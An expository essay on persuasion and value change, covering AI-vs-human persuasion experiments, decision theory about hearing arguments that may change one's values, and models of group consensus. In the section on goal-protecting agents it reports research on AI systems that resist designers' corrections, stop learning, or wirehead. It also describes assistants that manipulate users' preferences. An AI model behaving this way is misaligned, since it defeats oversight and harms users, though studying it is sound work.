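*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

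| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a separate estimate, so the final row doesn't add up to the same AI effect as the others.)

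The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

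Accuracy mattered much less. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. These findings fit fixed preferences only if people judge their sources poorly. They also fit Dietrich and List's account, because a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to mention a feature that comes to motivate the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between several explanations for why the number of claims matters.

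Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or listening were no more successful than those who relied on facts. This may differ from the canvassing results because these persuaders chose their own methods, whereas the experiment on immigrants assigned methods at random. The canvassers were also speaking face to face about groups that many voters disliked. I trust the canvassing experiment more on whether stories help in that setting, and the AI experiments more on what happens in a long text exchange about policy.

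### What was left months later

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The lasting effect was therefore much smaller than the same-day ratings alone would suggest.

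The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked with an AI or with one of 18 professional fundraisers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants had the same choice with another £1, and neither effect was detectable.

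A donation isn't necessarily better evidence of values than a survey answer, even though it costs the donor money. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so a donor may have cared about children all along and learned what her money could do. The later fading of the effect doesn't show whether her values had changed, because she may have forgotten the facts, or remembered them but stopped thinking about children in need when deciding what to do with her money.

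An experiment on campaign finance comes closer to separating which side people take from how much attention they give an issue. Panagopoulos and Krasno (2026) report that canvassing against reform may have strengthened voters' support for it. The canvassing also made the issue more salient to them, an effect still detectable four to seven months later. In a council debate, a speaker against the bus could likewise help the other side by getting the councillor to think about passengers without cars.

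### Movement during the conversation

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can also miss how people's views changed during it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid, after every message from an AI persuader. They sorted 84 people by how their ratings moved. A group of 44 barely changed, with an average shift of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 shifted by 0.44 on average, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The average shift for all 84, about 0.23, describes neither group well.

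The drift back happened while the AI was still arguing for the same side. Under the averaging rule for Bayesian beliefs, someone who weighed the early messages properly would not expect to retreat from them later. But the drift may be partly a statistical effect, because people whose ratings jumped partly by chance would tend to fall back anyway. The sorting method would also produce two groups even if people varied smoothly. The researchers also warn that repeated questions can change the answers. For example, a councillor who has to announce her position after every speech may stick to it to avoid looking indecisive.

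### Persuading people with fixed values and with their own

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating information from values. A persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal affected the safety of AI language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target knew only some of these effects. The researchers designed the proposals so that the target first preferred one, would prefer another if told everything, and would prefer the persuader's only if told some facts and not others.

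The first target was a computer program with fixed values that could be persuaded only by new facts. Human persuaders succeeded 29 per cent of the time when they had to find out the program's knowledge and values. OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 6 per cent of the time under the same condition, but 65 per cent when it was shown that information.

In the next experiment, the targets were people who had to act on values the researchers assigned them, and they earned a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the last experiment, people used their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The researchers also worked out how often the same messages would have persuaded the program.

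| Targets | Persuader | Persuaded the person | Would have persuaded the program | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with assigned values | Human | 35% | 1% | 34 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 58% | 9% | 49 |
| People with their own values | Human | 45% | 4% | 41 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 66% | 12% | 54 |

Moore and colleagues infer from the large gaps in the last experiment that persuaders were probably changing how people weighed the effects of the proposals. The table gives this only modest support. When people played assigned roles, the gaps had other causes. For example, when two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could choose the one the persuader wanted. Yet those gaps were only 7 points smaller for human persuaders, and 5 for o3, than when people used their own values.

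The survey was also a rough measure, and the researchers had to exclude more than half of the games in the last experiment because the target's first choice did not match the values they had inferred from it. People took the survey before the conversation, so it can't show what they valued afterwards. Even the example of o3 trying to reframe someone's values is ambiguous. o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, and a person could accept this and still care about safety as much as before, but think that strict controls were a poor way to get it.

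### Personal values over the years

Psychologists who follow the same people for years usually find that their values change slowly. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed adults in New Zealand for three years and found that those who held a value more strongly than others mostly continued to do so. Many of these psychologists use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values such as achievement, tradition and concern for others in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict. Bardi and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*, found across four longitudinal studies that when one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to become more important too, and conflicting ones less important.

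The panels give less support than they first seem to for the view that persuasion changes beliefs and leaves values alone. They show that values last, but not that they are stable under argument, since nobody tried to argue the participants out of them. People can also keep their positions relative to one another while everyone moves in the same direction. The questions are also very general. The councillor could give concern for others the same high rating every year while doubling the number of swimmers she would disappoint for one stranded passenger.

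Some evidence from online arguments suggests persuaders succeed by appealing to values people already hold. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes their mind. They used a language model to identify which of Schwartz's values each comment expressed. Awards were more common when the two people expressed compatible values from the start, and when their expressed values grew closer as they talked. The researchers interpreted the second pattern as persuaders adapting their arguments to the other person. But the poster could also have moved towards the persuader, and what people write in an argument may not match what they value.

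### Telling a change of values from a change of belief

The belief-only view explains the conspiracy dialogues well and can explain the donations, but it depends on people often misjudging sources and forgetting what they learn. The view that argument changes which features count fits the campaign finance result better, and it can explain why an effect fades in someone who remembers every fact. The survey question about the anti-discrimination law shows that how a question describes a policy can affect support for it, as the view about categories predicts. If people form some of their values during the exchange, we could also expect small lasting effects on their views of policies they had hardly considered. None of these experiments shows that a fundamental preference changed, though the canvassing results are compatible with such a change.

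How long a change lasts doesn't show whether it was a change in fundamental preferences. If the councillor learns that 350 passengers have no other way to reach the hospital, she may support the bus for the rest of her career without any change in her fundamental preferences. A harrowing story might change those preferences, but only for a week.

To detect a change in fundamental preferences, researchers could randomly assign councillors to hear the passenger figures, the same figures with patients' stories, or a talk about something else. Before the talk, just after it and six months later, they would ask each councillor how many passengers she thinks would be stranded. They would also ask her to choose between hypothetical projects, describing the consequences in full and avoiding words like "need". They could then work out from her choices how many swimmers she would disappoint to help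 one stranded passenger.

In the earlier example, with 3,000 pool users and 150 stranded passengers, a councillor who counts each passenger as 10 swimmers chooses the pool. She would switch to the bus if she came to believe that 350 passengers were stranded, because 350 × 10 is 3,500. She would also switch if she still believed there were 150 but now counted each as 30 swimmers, because 150 × 30 is 4,500. Her answers about the invented projects would show whether her estimate or her weighting had changed.

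Those questions mention stranded passengers to all the councillors, including those who heard the unrelated talk, so the groups should give similar answers if the stories only drew attention to the passengers. Suppose instead that the councillors who heard the stories value one passenger as much as 30 swimmers, while the others still say 10. The researchers would need to check whether the new rate depends on another belief, such as that voters will reward help for patients. They could repeat the choices after telling the councillors that no voter will ever find out what they chose. If the rate falls back to 10, the councillors wanted votes. If it stays at 30, carries over to projects that nobody discussed and is still there after six months, the most plausible explanation is a lasting change in a fundamental preference.

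A defender of fixed preferences could still attribute the change to a belief that the researchers forgot to ask about, so the researchers should publish their list of rival explanations before the first talk. They should also check that the councillors accept the stated consequences, because someone who has just heard from a dialysis patient may read "150 passengers" and imagine more.

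## Whether a rational agent should hear arguments that may change its values

If a debate might change what the councillor wants, she can ask beforehand whether to attend. Decision theorists' standard answer is that she should attend a debate that only informs her if she gives up nothing by listening, but this answer doesn't apply to a debate that might change her values.

### Why free information never hurts

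The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Frank Ramsey had already proved this in a note that appeared long after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

On the belief-only view, the pool is worth 6 to the councillor and the bus 4.4. If she votes now, she chooses the pool and gets 6. If she first reads the report, which is right 80 per cent of the time, there is a 0.38 chance that it says "many". The bus is then worth 7.05, so she chooses it. Otherwise she still chooses the pool. The expected value of reading the report before voting is therefore 0.38 × 7.05 + 0.62 × 6, or about 6.40.

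The general proof compares two quantities, using p(e) for the probability of a result e and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of option a given that result.

Deciding now: the largest value, over all options a, of Σ p(e) × EU(a | e)

Deciding after the evidence: Σ p(e) × (the largest value of EU(a | e))

Waiting for the evidence can't be worth less to the agent than choosing now, because whatever the evidence shows, she can still choose the option she would have chosen without it. Waiting is worth more if some possible result would make another option better.

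The evidence has to be free in every sense, so getting it can't take her time or embarrass her, and looking at it must not affect the thing she is deciding about. Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem's conclusion is "clearly false" without restrictions like these. Her probabilities and utilities also have to be precise. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible theories of how they should choose. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that doesn't make her certain of anything, such as a speech that only raises her probability of "many".

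### When the argument may change what she wants

Now suppose she can hear a speech that contains no new information about the passengers. The speech has a 0.5 chance of making her care about them so much that she votes for the bus. The bus is worth only 4.4 by her present values, so listening is worth 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.2. Staying away is worth 6, so she should refuse to listen even though the speech is free.

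Good's proof fails here because it assumes that her values stay fixed while she learns, so that she makes good use of her freedom to choose the pool afterwards. If her values change, she will still be free to choose the pool, but she might no longer want to.

Many speeches both give information and change the listener's values. Suppose the speaker also presents the report, and let q be the chance that he converts her to the bus whatever the report says. Listening is worth (1 − q) × 6.40 + q × 4.40, which is 6.40 − 2q. She should go if q is below 0.2, but reading the report at home would be better because it gives her the same information without the risk of conversion.

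This reasoning could justify a good deal of closed-mindedness. The councillor can resist it by treating her own values as fallible. If she thinks that speeches like this mainly convert people who have been underrating the passengers' claims, being converted would be evidence about what she ought to care about, and she could apply Good's reasoning to that question. But she would need grounds for trusting the speech, as she has for trusting the report. Her conversion would not be such evidence if the speaker could have converted her just as easily to the other side.

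### Agents that protect their goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument succeeds. In their model, each action has an ordinary effect on the world and also determines the utility function the agent will have at the next step. (In another version, it determines the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions.) They compare three kinds of agent:

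- a hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then;
- an ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now;
- a realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would choose.

The councillor could evaluate the speech in any of these ways. Suppose she will value the bus at 9 and the pool at 3 if the speech converts her.

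| Type of councillor | Value of listening | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5 | goes |
| Ignorant | 6, because she expects to choose the pool regardless | doesn't mind either way |
| Realistic | 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.2 | stays away |

Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each type. The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the top score of 1. If it discounts each later step by a further factor of γ, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. The program then has no reason to play good chess, and in the worst case it acts only to survive and keep receiving its score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

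The realistic agent makes only changes to itself that leave its actions optimal by its original utility function. If a change would make it act worse, by that function, in some situation that might arise, the change would lower its expected utility. The agent maximises expected utility, so it would not make the change. Omohundro's argument therefore works for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goals. An intelligent agent that doesn't do both may not protect its goals at all.

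Protecting a goal is desirable only if the goal is good. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant it to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. A councillor who avoids every moving speech runs a similar risk, since she protects her mistaken values as well as her good ones.

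### Getting what one wants by wanting something else

Even someone who judges everything by her present preferences can have reason to acquire new ones. In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, Macintosh (1993) describes a person who has many marbles and is tired of defending them against someone who wants as many as he can get. The owner offers the other person five marbles if he comes to want exactly five. If he keeps his present desire, he gets none, so judged by that desire, he should give it up.

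Macintosh's general rule is that a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would be more likely to achieve the original set's aims. He applies this rule to several well-known puzzles. In one, someone will receive a million dollars tonight if by then he wants to drink an unpleasant but harmless poison tomorrow. He doesn't have to drink it to collect the money.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what happens to an agent doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. The marble owner breaks that assumption by responding to what the other person wants. Suppose one of the councillor's colleagues can tell what she sincerely wants, and promises her a library, worth 3 to her, if she becomes a supporter of the bus. By her present values, being converted is now worth 4.4 + 3 = 7.4, and listening is worth 0.5 × 7.4 + 0.5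 × 6 = 6.7, so she should hear the speech.

The rule has a stranger consequence if the owner will give the five marbles only to someone who has come to hate marbles. The other person would come to hate them, get the marbles he now wants, and then wish he hadn't. Macintosh accepts this because the person has only his present preferences to choose by. An opponent might object that nobody can satisfy a preference by abandoning it, since the preference must still exist when the outcome arrives. Macintosh answers that people sensibly buy life insurance, although they will no longer be alive to want their families to have the money when it is paid.

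He also rejects the idea that prudence requires people to act on preferences they foresee having. In his example, he wants to spend his money on films now, but at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. If both preferences counted, he says, he would have to choose as if he preferred films to a house and a house to films, which is impossible. This does not seem to follow, because a parent whose children want different holidays can weigh one child's wishes against the other's without having contradictory wishes herself. A person might weigh the wishes of her present and later selves in the same way.

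### Giving past and later selves a say

Pettigrew (2017) takes this approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. His character Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Given her present values, police work would frustrate her because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she expects the job to make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation work does now. Another character, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but has just lost all interest when friends invite her to join a band. Pettigrew proposes that such people choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves.

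Suppose the councillor valued the pool at 8 and the bus at 2 when she was younger. The table compares staying away from the speech with hearing it and being converted.

| | Past self | Present self | Later self | Average of present and later selves | Average with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away and funds the pool | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Is converted and funds the bus | 2 | 4.4 | 9 | 6.7 | 5.76 |

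If her past self doesn't count and her present and later selves count equally, she should go and risk being converted. If those two selves have unequal weights, she should go only if her later self has more than about 0.35 of the total. If her past self has a fifth of the weight, she should stay away. Pettigrew calls the choice of weights part of the central problem.

To use the method, the councillor also needs some way of comparing how much her different selves care. As Pettigrew explains, utilities are like temperatures, which we can state equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We could halve all the later self's numbers without changing anything she prefers. The converted councillor would then value the bus at 4.5, the average of present and later selves would be 4.45, and the councillor should stay away.

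One way to compare a person's welfare before and after his preferences change is to set the best life at 1 and the worst at 0 under each set of preferences. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, does this for a struggling artist who might go to business school and acquire a banker's tastes. The artist's present preferences put life as a successful banker with those tastes at 0.3, but once he had the tastes he would rate the same life at 1. Voorhoeve sees a drawback in using either figure. Using 1 neglects the artist's present interest in deciding what sort of person to become, while using 0.3 disregards how he would later see his own life. Voorhoeve suggests judging welfare instead by a list of goods that people with different outlooks can all recognise as valuable.

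The councillor may also be unable to supply the later numbers. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies "transformative experiences", such as becoming a parent, which Ammann summarises as changing people permanently in ways they can hardly imagine beforehand. One speech about buses is unlikely to change the councillor that much, but a year spent accompanying dialysis patients might.

Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who would refuse to give any weight to his later self's wishes. The nobleman expects to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that gives the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of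 the man who asks as someone else.

The nobleman would reply to Pettigrew that a corrupted man has no claim to a share in the decision. Many people will sympathise with him, partly because they share his ideals. But a man with racist preferences could use the same reasoning to avoid a neighbour whose friendship might cure him of them. Macintosh's view of personal identity also limits the nobleman's claim. On that view, someone remains the same person if his later preferences develop rationally from his earlier ones, but might not if trauma or brainwashing produced them. The nobleman would then have to consider how his preferences changed as well as what he now wants.

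### Hearing an argument without acting on it

A person can sometimes listen and still protect her plans. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz analysed people who foresee that they will stop wanting to follow their own plans. He argued that they can commit themselves in advance, as Ulysses did, or choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended another option, resolute choice, in which a person carries out a plan because she adopted it, even when she would otherwise choose differently.

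These policies give different results if the councillor can get the report only by attending the speech and the speech has a 0.5 chance of converting her.

| What she does | What it is worth by her present values |
|---|---|
| Attends without expecting to change | 5.40 (she expects 6.40) |
| Foresees the change and stays away | 6 |
| Gives a colleague a binding instruction to follow the report, then attends | 6.40, minus the cost of the arrangement |
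| Resolves to follow the report, attends and keeps to her plan | 6.40 |

An arrangement with a colleague is worth making if the loss from making it is less than 0.40. Resolution involves no such loss but is harder to defend. If the speech converts the councillor and the report reads "few", her plan is to vote for the pool, which she no longer wants. McClennen argued that people who can be resolute do better than people who can't. That is true by her earlier values, but once she is converted she may ask why she should still vote by them.

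The argument for resolution is stronger when the change is temporary. Ulysses wanted to steer towards the rocks only while the song lasted, and was glad afterwards that he couldn't. If the councillor expects the effect of a speech to fade within a week, she can attend and ask the council to postpone the vote. If the change will last, a delay won't protect her present values, though it will give her time to hear replies.

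### Which changes of value are legitimate

A change in an agent's values can look good by her present values and bad by her later ones, or the reverse, so we might ask how the change comes about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not. Legitimacy here depends on the process, so two people can arrive at the same value even though only one of them did so legitimately.

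Ammann gives the example of a man who is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something. He goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. In another example, a woman comes to love jazz through a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Ammann suggests self-determination as the criterion, meaning how far the person chose the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who acquires the taste from a video recommendation system falls in between, since nobody forced him to watch but the system may have exploited his habits.

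By this criterion, the councillor has more to fear from a speaker who isolates her or rushes her into voting than from a debate in which she can question the speakers, hear the other side and leave. The kind of change also matters. Ammann distinguishes replacing a value from refining it. For example, someone who thought honesty forbids only false statements refines that value when she comes to think it also forbids misleading true ones. A person can often endorse a refinement by the value she started with, so she has less reason to guard against it.

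The criterion doesn't fit every case. The person who lost her taste for parties when a friend died neither chose that change nor could have stopped it, yet nothing about it seems illegitimate. A persuader can also leave someone able to back out while removing any wish to do so. Ammann accepts that the criterion would rule out some changes that most people would welcome, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button. But it does give the councillor a test she can apply before the speech, without knowing whether her present or her later values are better.

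### Assisting someone whose wants can change

An assistant who wants to help the agent faces the same questions and may influence the answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its designers had trained it only to maximise her future satisfaction, its best policy might have been to soothe her worries about her health until she was content with fast food.

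To study such cases, they adapt the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time in which an agent's actions affect both the state of the world and the rewards it receives. Usually one reward function scores everything. In their version, the function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, which the assistant's actions can change. The same event can then score differently under different values of θ, and the model leaves open which score should count.

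In their main example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at 100. If each exposure is scored by his preferences at the time, the total for three is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An assistant that maximises this total over more than two steps will always turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

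Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules an assistant could follow.

| The assistant maximises reward by | Main problem |
|---|---|
| the preferences the person has at each moment | it gains by making him easier to please, as with Bob |
| the preferences he has at the end | it can manipulate him freely, since his earlier objections don't count |
| the preferences he had at the start | it may prevent him from changing his mind |
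| the preferences he would have had without the assistant | it gives up on improving them, and may still influence him badly |
| his preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | often it can do nothing |
| his preferences at the next moment only | it may still use tricks that pay off at once, such as clickbait |
| one set of preferences regarded as correct | someone has to decide which set that is |
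| no single set, but only policies at least as good as inaction by every set he could come to have | often only inaction qualifies |

Relying on the person's starting preferences can even turn him against them. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

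The last rule in the table is the most cautious. A policy passes if, under every θ the person could reach, its expected utility is at least as high as that of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant chooses one that it can't improve under some θ without making it worse under another.

The speech about patients fails this test because it lowers the expected result from 6 to 5.2 by the councillor's present values. Giving her the report without the speech passes. It raises the result from 6 to 6.40 by her present values. By the values she would have if converted (9 for the bus and 3 for the pool), it raises the result from 3 to 0.38 × 9 + 0.62 × 3 = 5.28, because she might choose the bus. An assistant can therefore sometimes help a person without deciding which of her possible values is right, although in Bob's case the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

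Carroll and colleagues conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist, since each of the eight rules either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. They don't prove that every possible rule must fail. Their examples are simple, and they assume that the assistant knows how the person's preferences would change, but not knowing this would only make its task harder. They also note that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome, so a designer may need to know more than the numbers. One addition they suggest would let people score the changes in their preferences directly. Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist as such, much as Voorhoeve's artist objects to becoming a banker.

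*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes changes in people's moral preferences that an AI system should follow from changes it might ignore. It suggests weighting people's answers differently when the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers vary at random. But a designer has to know why the answers changed before choosing a method. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring how well a system satisfies expressed preferences can't show whether it respects people's agency or has shaped what they want. Both give reasons to examine the process behind a change, though designers would still have to decide which processes to allow.

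*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than a single user. In a population, the effects of alignment also depend on who influences whom and how much people differ. If every councillor used the same assistant, a change in one councillor's values could reach the others through both the assistant's advice and what she said in the debate.

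## Whether a group can reach a lasting consensus about needs

If one councillor changes her mind and supports funding a bus, a majority still has to agree with her before the council can fund it. Passengers will also want that majority to hold at next year's budget. People often hope that a council will agree more easily, and for longer, if it debates what residents need rather than what they want.

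### Why needs look steadier than wants

The philosopher David Wiggins gave the best-known grounds for that hope in the 1980s. He held that a person needs something if she will suffer harm without it in every future that is realistically and morally open to her. Whether a dialysis patient needs transport therefore depends on her kidneys, her income and the roads, not on what she or the council thinks. Wants do depend on how a person sees things, so the patient may stop wanting a taxi when she hears the fare, but she still needs to get to the hospital. On this definition, persuasion can change whether people recognise a need but not whether the need exists.

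Landwehr's *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation* gives an example of a derived preference that changes while the basic preference stays the same. Someone who wants a long life switches from fresh vegetables to frozen ones when she learns that the frozen ones contain more vitamins. A group's shared need might stay fixed in the same way, with the members arguing only about how to meet it.

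Another philosopher, David Braybrooke, tried to make needs usable in policy. He listed them, from food, water, rest and exercise to companionship, education and recreation, and proposed a minimum standard of provision for each. The minimum is whatever a person requires to function as a parent, householder, worker and citizen, so a dialysis patient is entitled to more medical care than her neighbour. Braybrooke thought a society should meet these standards before it serves mere preferences, much as the councillor puts needs before conveniences. But exercise and recreation are on his list, so the pool's supporters can say that they are defending needs too. The council would then have to ask who would fall below the minimum if the pool closed. Some residents may, perhaps those with bad joints who can't exercise anywhere else.

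The political theorist Nancy Fraser argued that disputes like this are normal in politics. Nearly everyone accepts that homeless people in a cold climate need shelter, but they disagree about whether this means a hostel bed, a rent subsidy or a permanent home. Fraser also pointed to struggles over whether a need is a public matter and who has the authority to define it. All the councillors may agree that patients need to reach the hospital, and still disagree about whether families should drive them, whether doctors or passengers should decide what counts as adequate transport, and whether taxi vouchers would be enough. Agreement on the thin claim could last for decades without settling much. Wiggins can accept all this, since he was defining what makes a claim of need true, and people can dispute true claims.

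Experiments suggest that talk of needs brings people closer to agreement, within limits. In 1984 Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel published a study in which people divided 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body extracted 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's extracted 50 from either. About four in five people gave Jones eight grapefruits and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams. When other people were told that the same proportions described how much the two men liked the fruit, fewer than a third chose that division. Agreement about needs also weakened when Smith's body was much worse at extracting the vitamin, so that Jones had to give up far more to make the amounts equal. Well under half of people still chose equality in that case.

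Those people answered alone, but the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to discuss how a society should distribute income and to agree on a principle before they knew what income each would receive. Nearly all the groups reached unanimity, and most chose to make average income as high as possible above a guaranteed floor, which is close to Braybrooke's minimum standards. Still, the students agreed in one laboratory session, before anyone knew who would pay for the floor, whereas councillors usually know whose ward will lose the pool.

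### Agreement by repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group could come to agree by repeatedly averaging its members' opinions. Suppose a council panel has to estimate how much a household on the estate would need each week for taxis if the bus stopped. Asha puts it at £10, Ben at £20 and Carol at £60. In each round, every member replaces her or his estimate with a weighted average of the panel's estimates:

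xᵢ(t+1) = Σ wᵢⱼ × xⱼ(t), summed over the members j,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j. Asha gives half the weight to herself and half to Ben. Ben gives half to himself and a quarter to each of the others. Carol gives half to Ben and half to herself.

| Round | Asha | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 15 | 27.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 21.25 | 27.5 | 33.75 |
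| 3 | 24.38 | 27.5 | 30.63 |

The gap between Asha and Carol halves every round, and all three settle at £27.50. We can find this figure without going through the rounds by giving each member a share of influence, vⱼ, such that the shares add up to 1 and

vⱼ = Σ vᵢ × wᵢⱼ, summed over the members i.

The shares here are 0.25 for Asha, 0.5 for Ben and 0.25 for Carol. The average weighted by these shares stays the same from round to round, so the final figure must equal the starting average, 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 27.5. Ben has twice the influence of either colleague because both of them listen to him.

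DeGroot proved that a group with fixed weights will converge from any first estimates if, after some number of rounds, at least one member's original opinion has some weight in everyone's estimate, including that member's own. Suppose this weight is at least δ for everybody. A share δ of any two members' estimates is then the same, so they differ by at most 1 − δ times the largest original gap in the group. With repetition, the largest gap shrinks toward zero. On this panel everyone gives Ben at least half the weight, so the largest gap at least halves in every round.

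The condition fails if the panel splits into two camps that never listen to each other. It also fails if two members keep adopting each other's last estimate, because they will swap figures for ever. But it holds if Carol listens to nobody. Asha's and Ben's estimates then move towards hers, reaching about £49 and £52 after ten rounds, and everyone eventually agrees on £60. The model doesn't require Carol to be right, so an observer who saw only the final agreement couldn't tell whether the panel had pooled its knowledge or deferred to her.

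The model also takes the weights as given. Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty*, note that how members choose and revise their weights remains an open problem. They model it with assumptions about behaviour, such as how much a member wants an early agreement and how willing she is to leave her first position. They also add a mediator, who proposes the point z that minimises

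Σ wᵢ × d(z, xᵢ)²,

where d is the distance between two opinions and wᵢ is the weight the mediator gives to member i. For sums of money, z is the weighted average, so a mediator who counted the panel equally would propose £30. Carol might accept £30 in order to get a decision and go on believing that the household needs £60. Koundouri and colleagues had in mind cases such as climate negotiations, where nobody can force the parties to comply, and there acceptance may be enough. It is a weaker kind of agreement than the one DeGroot described, in which Carol's own estimate changes.

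### Attachment and deafness

People rarely let go of their first opinions completely. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, two sociologists, added this to DeGroot's model. In their version, a member gives a share s of the weight to the group's latest opinions and the rest to her own starting point:

xᵢ(t+1) = s × Σ wᵢⱼ × xⱼ(t) + (1 − s) × xᵢ(0).

If all three panel members have s = 0.5, they settle at about £14.60, £23.75 and £47.90, however long they talk. Equally stubborn members never agree, even if they are only slightly attached to their first opinions. With s = 0.9, they end at about £23.70, £26.75 and £32.80. But if only Carol is attached to her first opinion, the whole panel ends at £60, just as it did when she refused to listen at all. One slightly stubborn member can therefore decide the result for an otherwise open-minded panel.

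Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause modelled people who ignore views too far from their own. Each member takes a plain average of all the opinions within a certain distance. If that distance is £20, Asha and Ben hear each other and meet at £15, but Carol hears nobody and stays at £60. If a fourth member, Dev, joins at the start with £40, he is just close enough to hear both Ben and Carol, and all four meet at £32 after four rounds. If Dev arrives one round later, Asha and Ben have already moved to £15, too far away to hear him. He and Carol meet at £50, and the split is permanent. So a new member can make a consensus possible, but the result may depend heavily on when he joins.

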